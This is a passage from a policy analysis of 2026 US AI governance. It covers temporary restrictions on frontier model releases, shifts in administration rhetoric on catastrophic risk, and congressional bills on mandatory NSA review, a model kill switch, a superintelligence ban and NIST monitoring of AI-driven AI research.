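The June restrictions kept GPT-5.6 from the general public for about two weeks and Fable 5 off the market for nearly three. The delays were short, but Biden's order gave no official the power to impose them. An accelerationist who judged the two presidents only by what they did to frontier models might reasonably prefer Biden's reporting rule, which companies could read in advance.

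The administration's language changed much less. At the start of the June order, it refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". In September, two weeks before the hoax posts, Michael Kratsios persuaded the other G20 members to endorse non-binding principles that reserve new regulation for problems existing laws cannot handle. Officials kept describing their policy as hands-off while they decided which organisations could use Mythos 5.

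The administration's practice on catastrophic risk hardly changed, since the 2026 order left out loss of control, as the 2025 statement on CAISI had. But its language became more hostile. Vance had spoken of "hand-wringing" in Paris, and the president later called the danger a hoax. The task force on superintelligence might be an exception, but it had not reported by early December.

The limited change in practice is better evidence of Mythos's abilities than of either side's influence. Existential-risk researchers had asked for testing for years, and accelerationists weakened the order once they heard about it, but neither group persuaded the government to adopt its view of AI. Officials were responding only to a hacking tool, much as they might have responded to any other new weapon.

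Several members of Congress want to replace these informal arrangements with law. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would make the NSA's review compulsory and penalise companies that refused it. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to shut down their models, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and prison sentences of up to 20 years. A more modest bill, from George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, would have NIST monitor how companies use AI to do AI research. That use of AI was the first of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down.
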